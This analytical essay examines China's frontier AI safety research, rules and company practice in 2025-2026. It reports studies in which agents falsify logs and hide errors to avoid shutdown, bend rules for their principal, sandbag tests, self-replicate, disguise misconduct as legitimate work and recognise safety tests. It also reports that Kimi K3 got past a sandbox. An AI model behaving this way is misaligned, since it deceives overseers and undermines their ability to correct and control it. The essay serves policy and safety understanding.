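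Ten papers a month would still be more than Concordia's entire count for mid-2023, which included papers on watermarks and deepfake detection. On the narrowest definition, then, China's field of research on loss of control is small but has probably grown quickly.

Some research is hard to classify as work on either frontier risks or political and cultural conformity. In 2024 Concordia counted FLAMES as frontier safety work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used this test to check models for harmful answers and for their fit with Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia also counted the same laboratory's SALAD-Bench, which has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

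### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is clearly about frontier risk. It applies a framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI. The framework has red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which mark concrete threats that could lead to those outcomes. To draw the lines, the researchers consider where a model would operate, who or what would cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

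A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, where developers can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, its release or both until they have reduced the risk.

The laboratory looked at seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. In the deception tests, for example, it checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. To count as self-replicating, an agent had to put a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The three risks closest to loss of control (deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication) take up about 30 of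 the 79 pages of risk results.

The researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. No model crossed a red line, and all were rated green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled research. Most were also rated green for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were rated yellow.

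Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at changing people's opinions. The laboratory said that without more detailed work, it couldn't rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It also found that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion.

These results are reassuring only about the models of mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. The laboratory trains large models but included none of its own among the 18, so it avoided the hardest test of its independence. Still, it published unwelcome findings about recent models in general, and anyone with access to the models could challenge those findings. A short statement of principles would have taken much less work than testing 18 models for seven kinds of risk, if the aim had been to impress foreign visitors.

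The text is partly diplomatic. It describes AI safety as a "global public good", the theme of a policy report that the laboratory released at the World AI Conference a year earlier. In that report, the laboratory asked governments to pay for safety research and share the results widely. The laboratory would receive some of the money, so it has an obvious reason to recommend this, but the recommendation may still be right.

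### Agents that falsify their logs

By early 2026, Chinese researchers had moved on to studying how AI agents behave. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile gave agents tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. According to Concordia AI, eight of the ten frontier models tested misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time.

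The team identified two main triggers for deception and rule-breaking. When there were signs that an agent might be shut down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. When it served a particular person or organisation, it bent the rules in their favour at the expense of everyone else's safety. Better reasoning mostly replaced strategic deception with open rule-breaking that the agent justified in its own reasoning.

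The 65 percent figure is alarming, but it comes from dilemmas the researchers built, in which obedience and ethics conflicted and a well-behaved agent had to give up. Real users rarely create such dilemmas, so the figure doesn't mean that agents misbehave on most ordinary tasks.

A second paper, *AutoControl Arena*, addresses the difficulty of building realistic environments for such experiments. A test might need an imitation company with files, databases and staff who answer messages. Building one by hand is slow, but if a language model generates everything during the test, details can become inconsistent. For example, a file that an agent deleted might reappear.

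Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues built test environments for AI agents. Ordinary program code runs the files, databases and tools, which have to stay consistent, while a language model supplies the dialogue and other flexible parts. In these environments, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, and stronger ones were more likely to disguise misconduct as legitimate work. If that pattern holds, simple safety tests could become less reliable as models improve.

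Both papers were out by spring 2026, months before Framework 3.0, so TC260 could have cited Chinese experiments alongside the industry reports it cited. The drafters either didn't know of the papers or found incidents at well-known companies more persuasive than dilemmas staged in a laboratory.

### Who writes the papers and who pays

Universities do most of the research. Concordia's July 2026 edition lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, or about six of the 57 in April. In 2024, Concordia counted a group as "key" if one of its senior researchers was among the last two or three authors of at least three papers in the past year. If Concordia kept that threshold, the rise from 11 groups to 28 partly reflects the larger number of papers and not only new teams.

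Author lists can make an institute look bigger than it is. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing frontier risks, has 21 authors, 20 of whom give the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as an affiliation. All but one of the 20 also list another employer or university. Most belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several to the academy's university, so some are probably students.

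The same list contains one of the clearer signs of official interest. Nearly all the authors belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is OpenAI's term for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. "Key laboratory" is an official designation, so the city has apparently endorsed research on a frontier risk. But a title is easy to give, and it doesn't show how much money or computing power the laboratory receives.

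Companies appear mostly as partners. Tencent and ByteDance employees co-wrote papers that Concordia listed in spring 2026. In November, five people from Concordia and three from the model developer Z.AI wrote a guide to managing the risks of models that anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Yet according to jacquesthibs, Z.AI, also called Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of development that worried Gao in 2021.

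Companies publish much less about their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis found safety test results for only 31 of 857 releases by leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may test more than they disclose.

The affiliations show that public institutions pay most of the researchers' salaries, but not that officials chose the subject. Acknowledgements would be more informative because Chinese scientists usually list their grants there, but Concordia sorts papers by topic and author and does not classify the grants behind them. If a paper on deceptive agents listed an NSFC grant for image recognition, a scientist had probably used an existing grant to work on a different subject. If the grant came from a programme on loss of control, the state would have chosen the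 subject.

Counting the grants in Concordia's database would therefore give better evidence of government priorities than counting the papers. It would also be tedious, because a paper with authors from four institutions may list six funders but not which one paid for what.

### Which came first, the papers or the policy?

Chinese researchers were working on several of the main ideas before official texts described them. By May 2024, for example, Tianjin University's OpenEval test already checked models for "self-awareness" and "power-seeking". TC260 described an AI with both traits four months later. If officials set the agenda, most Chinese papers on a danger should appear after an official text has described it.

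| Idea | Chinese research | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself and surpasses human control | Gao's article, June 2021 | 3.0, September 2026 |
| Self-awareness and power-seeking | OpenEval, by May 2024 | 1.0, September 2024 |
| Models that hide their abilities from testers | Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
| AI that copies itself | Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | 1.0, September 2024 |

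Earlier Chinese papers may exist on any of these ideas, and most of the ideas are older still and came from abroad. The table is therefore evidence that researchers don't wait for official wording, but it can't show that researchers caused that wording. Self-replication is an exception, since TC260 wrote about it before the Shanghai laboratory published its tests.

Later in 2025, another Chinese team tried to measure the risk of agents copying themselves, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also covered new official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Researchers were becoming more specific about these risks than the people who would have to manage an emergency.

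The growth in papers is harder to interpret, but ChatGPT is a more likely cause than Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia's higher monthly rate begins in November 2023, just after Xi announced the initiative and a year after ChatGPT gave everyone a powerful model to study. Papers take months to write, and Chinese groups had already published three broad surveys of alignment and model evaluation by then, according to AI Safety in China.

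Interpretability research also suggests that researchers don't simply follow official requests. The NSFC was already running its programme on explainable AI in 2023, yet Concordia found in 2024 that little Chinese safety research tried to explain how frontier models work, and the subject was among the least common in its count. This is partly because scientists often do this work on smaller models, which Concordia leaves out.

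Research can influence policy because some of the same people work on both. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's AI safety working group. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and Gao had led an earlier session. A few months after his briefing, Zheng warned that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's report from the World AI Conference. We don't know whether he or Gao raised this danger with the Politburo.

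Gao and his co-authors had also discussed the "intelligence explosion" five years before *Qiushi* warned of it. The scientists have evidently had some influence on official language, but they have had less on the funding calls, where their most worrying scenarios still don't appear.

### Academic fashion and foreign ideas

A sceptic could still argue, despite these dates, that Chinese academics are following foreign colleagues rather than their own government. There is good evidence for this. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that a 2026 index of AI research found work in mainland China the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. Agents were a very popular topic that year, and Concordia links the many papers on them to the recent attention to agent security in China.

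Foreign ideas about safety also reach China quickly. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, and an influential WeChat account summarised it faithfully the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) says the Chinese technology media have received such essays surprisingly well.

Even the Shanghai laboratory draws on foreign work. It ran some tests with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. Its yellow lines come from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents them as an extension of safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Under that policy, Anthropic commits to stronger precautions as its models become more capable.

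Researchers can borrow foreign tools and still care about the risks they study, so borrowing is not a sign of insincerity. Using the same software as the British institute also makes results easier to compare, which matters if China and Britain ever have to agree on whether a model is dangerous. The popularity of agents explains why a team would study them, but not why it would study whether they falsify logs to avoid being shut down. A team that only wanted to publish on agents could have worked on making them better at ordinary tasks.

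Fashion may still explain part of that choice, because papers on deceptive AI attract readers and citations abroad. The Shanghai evaluation is harder to explain this way, because testing 18 models for seven risks requires an institution to commit staff and computers, while a student can write a fashionable paper in a few months.

The objection is stronger when someone uses the number of papers to argue that frontier risk is a priority for the Chinese state. Scientists can produce 57 papers in a month because the subject interests them, foreign colleagues work on it, or they want to be cited, even if no official has decided that China needs the research.

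## What regulators require and what companies do

A company loses nothing by publishing a paper about deceptive agents, but a rule can keep its model off the market. China requires companies to test their AI before launch, mostly for what it tells users. The clearest cases of Chinese companies going beyond the rules in 2026 were efforts to make their models less useful to hackers. There is much less evidence of companies taking voluntary steps against loss of control.

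### What a company has to test before launch

The main binding rule is still the Interim Measures of 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the measures apply to public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. They must also show that each model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, treats businesses fairly, respects people's rights, and is sufficiently transparent and reliable.

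The risk categories in the 2025 standard that Colville examined cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A question about making a bomb might fit under content safety, but none of the categories is about models that resist control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk, which suggests that the current assessment doesn't include them.

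Companies have to pass the assessment to offer even a weak chatbot to the public, but not to run a very capable model only in their own laboratories. Basing the requirement on a service's audience makes sense for controlling propaganda but is a poor way to prevent loss of control, since a model could escape while its developer is still testing it. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 when the model got past the British sandbox in August 2026, so any Chinese assessment before the launch either didn't test for that ability or didn't treat it as a reason to stop the release.

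Chinese rules also exempt research and the open release of models, according to a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China. Its authors include the legal scholars Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that the exemptions help innovation but want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. That is probably right, since Beijing has informal ways to stop a company. But because of the exemption, officials may not have had to make any decision about these releases.

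In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time. She helped draft one of the proposals for a Chinese AI law, so she knows the rules well and has no obvious reason to make them look weak.

The same test method can serve different concerns. In one test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group read the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote before its answers. They found sensitive material in 6 percent of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk". Foreign researchers read such reasoning to find out whether a model is planning to deceive them. CAICT also recommended this use in January 2026.

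### A binding rule on AI companions

The CAC can impose binding rules on companies quickly when it wants to. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that keep up an emotional relationship with their users. It issued the final regulation with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Companies may no longer offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14.

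The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only that the company take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected the CAC to remove requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale.

The process took about seven months. TC260 first described loss of control in September 2024, and regulators have apparently not set similarly detailed binding requirements for it since. The CAC could have told developers to run some tests for deception and report the results, even without setting a pass mark, though it is easier to specify what a chatbot mustn't offer a child than how a developer should prove that a model won't resist shutdown.

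### Emergency plans and rules for agents

Several newer instruments come closer to frontier risk, though the ones that come closest have little legal force.

| Instrument | Legal force | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | None of the pass criteria is about it |
| Basic security standard, 2025 | Voluntary on paper, needed in practice for filing | No category for it |
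| Emergency-response guide, September 2025 | Not binding | No reference to it |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Depends on standards still to come |
| AI companion regulation, July 2026 | Binding | None |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Official guidance | Name "operational loss of control" |
| TC260 report on agents, spring 2026 | None | Proposes limits on autonomy and ways to intervene |

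The background to the emergency guide is China's National Emergency Response Plan, which in February 2025 listed AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But the list also includes network data security, so an official could have added AI with a large data leak in mind.

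TC260's guide, published on 22 September 2025, fits the more modest interpretation. It covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades incidents on four levels. The example for the top level is mass AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the example for the second is a large leak of sensitive personal data. TC260 treats a model explaining hacking techniques to a user as a content security incident. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide and none to loss of control.

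TC260 grades an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Suppose a model copied itself to an outside server and somebody deleted the copy an hour later. The incident might rate low on all three measures and be placed in the lowest level, even though it would be one of the most important warnings a government could get.

TC260's guide recommends real-time monitoring of a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, regular drills, and a team that can suspend the service and notify regulators. A company that had practised these measures for a data leak could still be better prepared for a worse emergency, such as a model acting against its instructions. But suspending the service would not help much if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

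The agent guidelines that the CAC and other agencies jointly issued in May 2026 are more relevant. They call on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times writes that the guidelines "require" these things, which is probably too strong, since official guidance of this kind sets a direction without creating offences. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so the term may refer to an ordinary malfunction as much as to a model with aims of its own.

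TC260's 90-page report on agents identifies 11 threats, mainly practical ones such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI thinks a basic security framework is the most likely of the report's proposed standards to appear first. Companies will have nothing to comply with until TC260 writes these standards and a regulator relies on them.

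The ethics review measures apply at an earlier stage than the other binding rules. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they start, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These committees could stop a dangerous experiment before there is a model to file. But each institution appoints its own committee or pays an outside centre to do the review, and much depends on the supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute are planning.

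Courts may push companies in the same direction. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a new opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives a company a financial reason to control its agents. The incentive is strongest for harms with a victim who can sue, and weak for near misses and for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

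Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require models to pass any test, so China generally checks more before launch. But China apparently has no binding law that covers loss of control, as California does.

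Overall, these rules fit forward hedging better than sincere concern. Officials now have reporting channels, severity levels, ethics committees and guidelines that they could tighten later, but no requirement yet would stop a Chinese company from launching a model because it deceived its testers.

Legislation may not change this any time soon. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. In April, two articles in state media had argued against a unified law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe".

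### Nine safety results at launch

Of the 31 releases with a published safety test result in the SemiAnalysis count, only nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review, citing Reuters. The count covers 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of them. The remaining 13 apparently had some safety information but no result for that particular model.

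The publication date matters because results that arrive after launch can't help anyone decide whether to use the model or whether it should have been released. By that standard, about one release in a hundred had useful results.

The 3.6 percent figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are because it counts all 857 releases. That is an average of 95 per company, so most cannot have been flagship models. Some also date from 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. If, hypothetically, only 90 of the releases were frontier models and all 31 results belonged to them, about a third of the frontier models would have a result, which is still poor but much higher than 3.6 percent.

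The figure also has no foreign equivalent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading companies in several countries, found in December 2025 that Z.AI had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. Its reviewers complained that even the companies that had done the most covered important risks badly, and that outside reviews were far from independent. Weak safety practice is therefore not unique to China. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

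DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. This counts against the view that Chinese companies test only to impress foreigners, because unpublished results would not serve that purpose. DeepSeek may have wanted to know the results itself, or an official may have asked for them.

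However, outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were, whether a model failed, or whether DeepSeek changed anything afterwards. One of its employees co-wrote the *Science* article, which urges Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety. DeepSeek could follow this advice by publishing the results it already has.

### Z.AI delays its weights

In August 2026 Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify the model on one's own computers. The company's reason was cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

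Z.AI added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work when customers use the model through Z.AI's own service. Somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without them and try to remove the refusals with further training. The delay therefore gave defenders time to repair their software but did not make the eventual release much safer.

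The weights were public by 22 October, at most about ten weeks after launch. The delay was a small but real sacrifice for a company that competes on openness.

Z.AI was also advertising the ability that made the model dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company claimed its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software such as the Linux kernel. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders, but Axios saw Chinese laboratories tuning open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American ones slowed their releases. The delay on safety grounds also served Z.AI's marketing, because it signaled to customers that the product was powerful.

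### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. It filtered cyberattack material out of the model's training data and the simulated tasks it practised on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

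Filtering suits open models better than screening requests does, because users can't switch it off. They could still train the model on hacking material, but that takes data, skill and computing power.

The size of the effect is less impressive. Moonshot's filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points by which the unfiltered model beat its predecessor, about a sixth of the gain. The filtered model fails 19 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the unfiltered version, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts with the filtered model would succeed about 96 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for a single attempt with the unfiltered model. But a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again, so filtering helps more than this calculation suggests.

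Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the outer limit of cyber capabilities, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. This standard is relative, because if a competitor publishes a better hacking model, Moonshot and other companies can match it without extending the limit. The standard would therefore slow a race a little but not stop it.

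The company may also have been thinking of the government. A week earlier, the commerce and science ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that discover vulnerabilities. The ministries' stated concern was that someone could use these technologies against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core state systems.

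Filtering has to happen before or during training, so Moonshot must have decided on it before the draft came out, but it could have anticipated the controls. Graylin and colleagues mention July press reports that officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places the announcement in the context of general fear about AI-powered hacking, which would give any company a reason to look responsible.

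Either way, Moonshot knowingly released a model that was worse at something customers pay for, which is stronger evidence than any pledge the company has signed. But it is evidence about cyber misuse. The filter might also slightly reduce the danger of an escape, because better hacking skills help a model get out of a sandbox, but it doesn't affect whether a model would try to escape.

### Misuse improves and loss of control does not

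Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks this difference between misuse and loss of control. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 leading developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

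The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so part of the rise may come from a change in method. Such an index can also rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards are as good as before.

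These results cover foreign developers too, so they don't show that Chinese companies in particular neglect loss of control, but they are consistent with what Z.AI and Moonshot did. A company can remove hacking material from a model's training data or make the model refuse a hacker's request, but it has no equally simple way to remove a tendency to deceive, because nobody knows exactly which data produce it.

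Models may also be getting better at recognizing some tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that within months Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will score as safer than it is. This affects tests for loss of control more than tests for hacking, where a tester can check whether the attack worked.

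### Testing Graylin's account

Alvin Wang Graylin reported from Shanghai in July 2026 that laboratories treat safety as compliance and regulators focus on content. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress in China, but that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

His evidence consists of conversations at a conference, mostly with unnamed people. Engineers may complain about rules to a sympathetic visitor and still care about safety. But his contacts included people close to the regulators, and what they told him closely matches the written rules.

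Later events count against the first part of his account. No published rule required Z.AI to delay releasing its weights in August or Moonshot to filter its data in October. ByteDance also created its safety department in October, although its existing staff already handled compliance. Companies that saw safety only as compliance would not have taken these steps unless they expected new rules. The draft export controls make it plausible that Moonshot expected them, but less plausible that Z.AI did, since it acted two months before the draft.

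The second part of his account also needs some revision. In September the CAC drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, and a month later two ministries proposed controls on AI hacking tools. Regulators are clearly interested in more than content now. But the CAC's statement was a warning, and the proposed controls, which would be binding, are about misuse.

Graylin's prediction has therefore held up better than his description. Chinese companies and ministries have acted on risks from bad actors, particularly hackers, but have done little visible work on models that might disobey. Self-interest would also produce this pattern. A company whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital faces angry customers and perhaps a lawsuit, and a government worries about attacks on its own networks. Everyone would benefit from preventing a loss of control, but the company doing the research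 would pay for it alone.

ByteDance is a partial exception because its new department is supposed to prepare for unknown risks as well as misuse. If the department published a test result, especially an unfavourable one, that would be good evidence that Graylin's account is out of date.

### Too few chips for testing

In response to the charge that they neglect safety, several of the people Graylin met said the United States would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power if it really cared about AI safety. They argued that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

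Chinese AI companies do face a shortage of advanced chips. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones, and that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware abroad, which they access through partners. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. Thorough tests of agents need many long runs, so choosing between those tests and a better model is harder for a Chinese company than for an American one.

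But the chip shortage explains only part of the companies' conduct. Publishing an existing result takes almost no computing power, yet DeepSeek has not done so. xAI has one of the largest computing clusters in the world and got the same failing grade. More chips would let Chinese companies test more, but nothing would require them to do so.

The argument also suits the people who make it, since the request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American restriction lists. It may still be sincere. It also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that a Chinese laboratory's tests for deception are better evidence of worry than a rich American laboratory's, because if computing power is scarce, the Chinese laboratory gives up more to run them.
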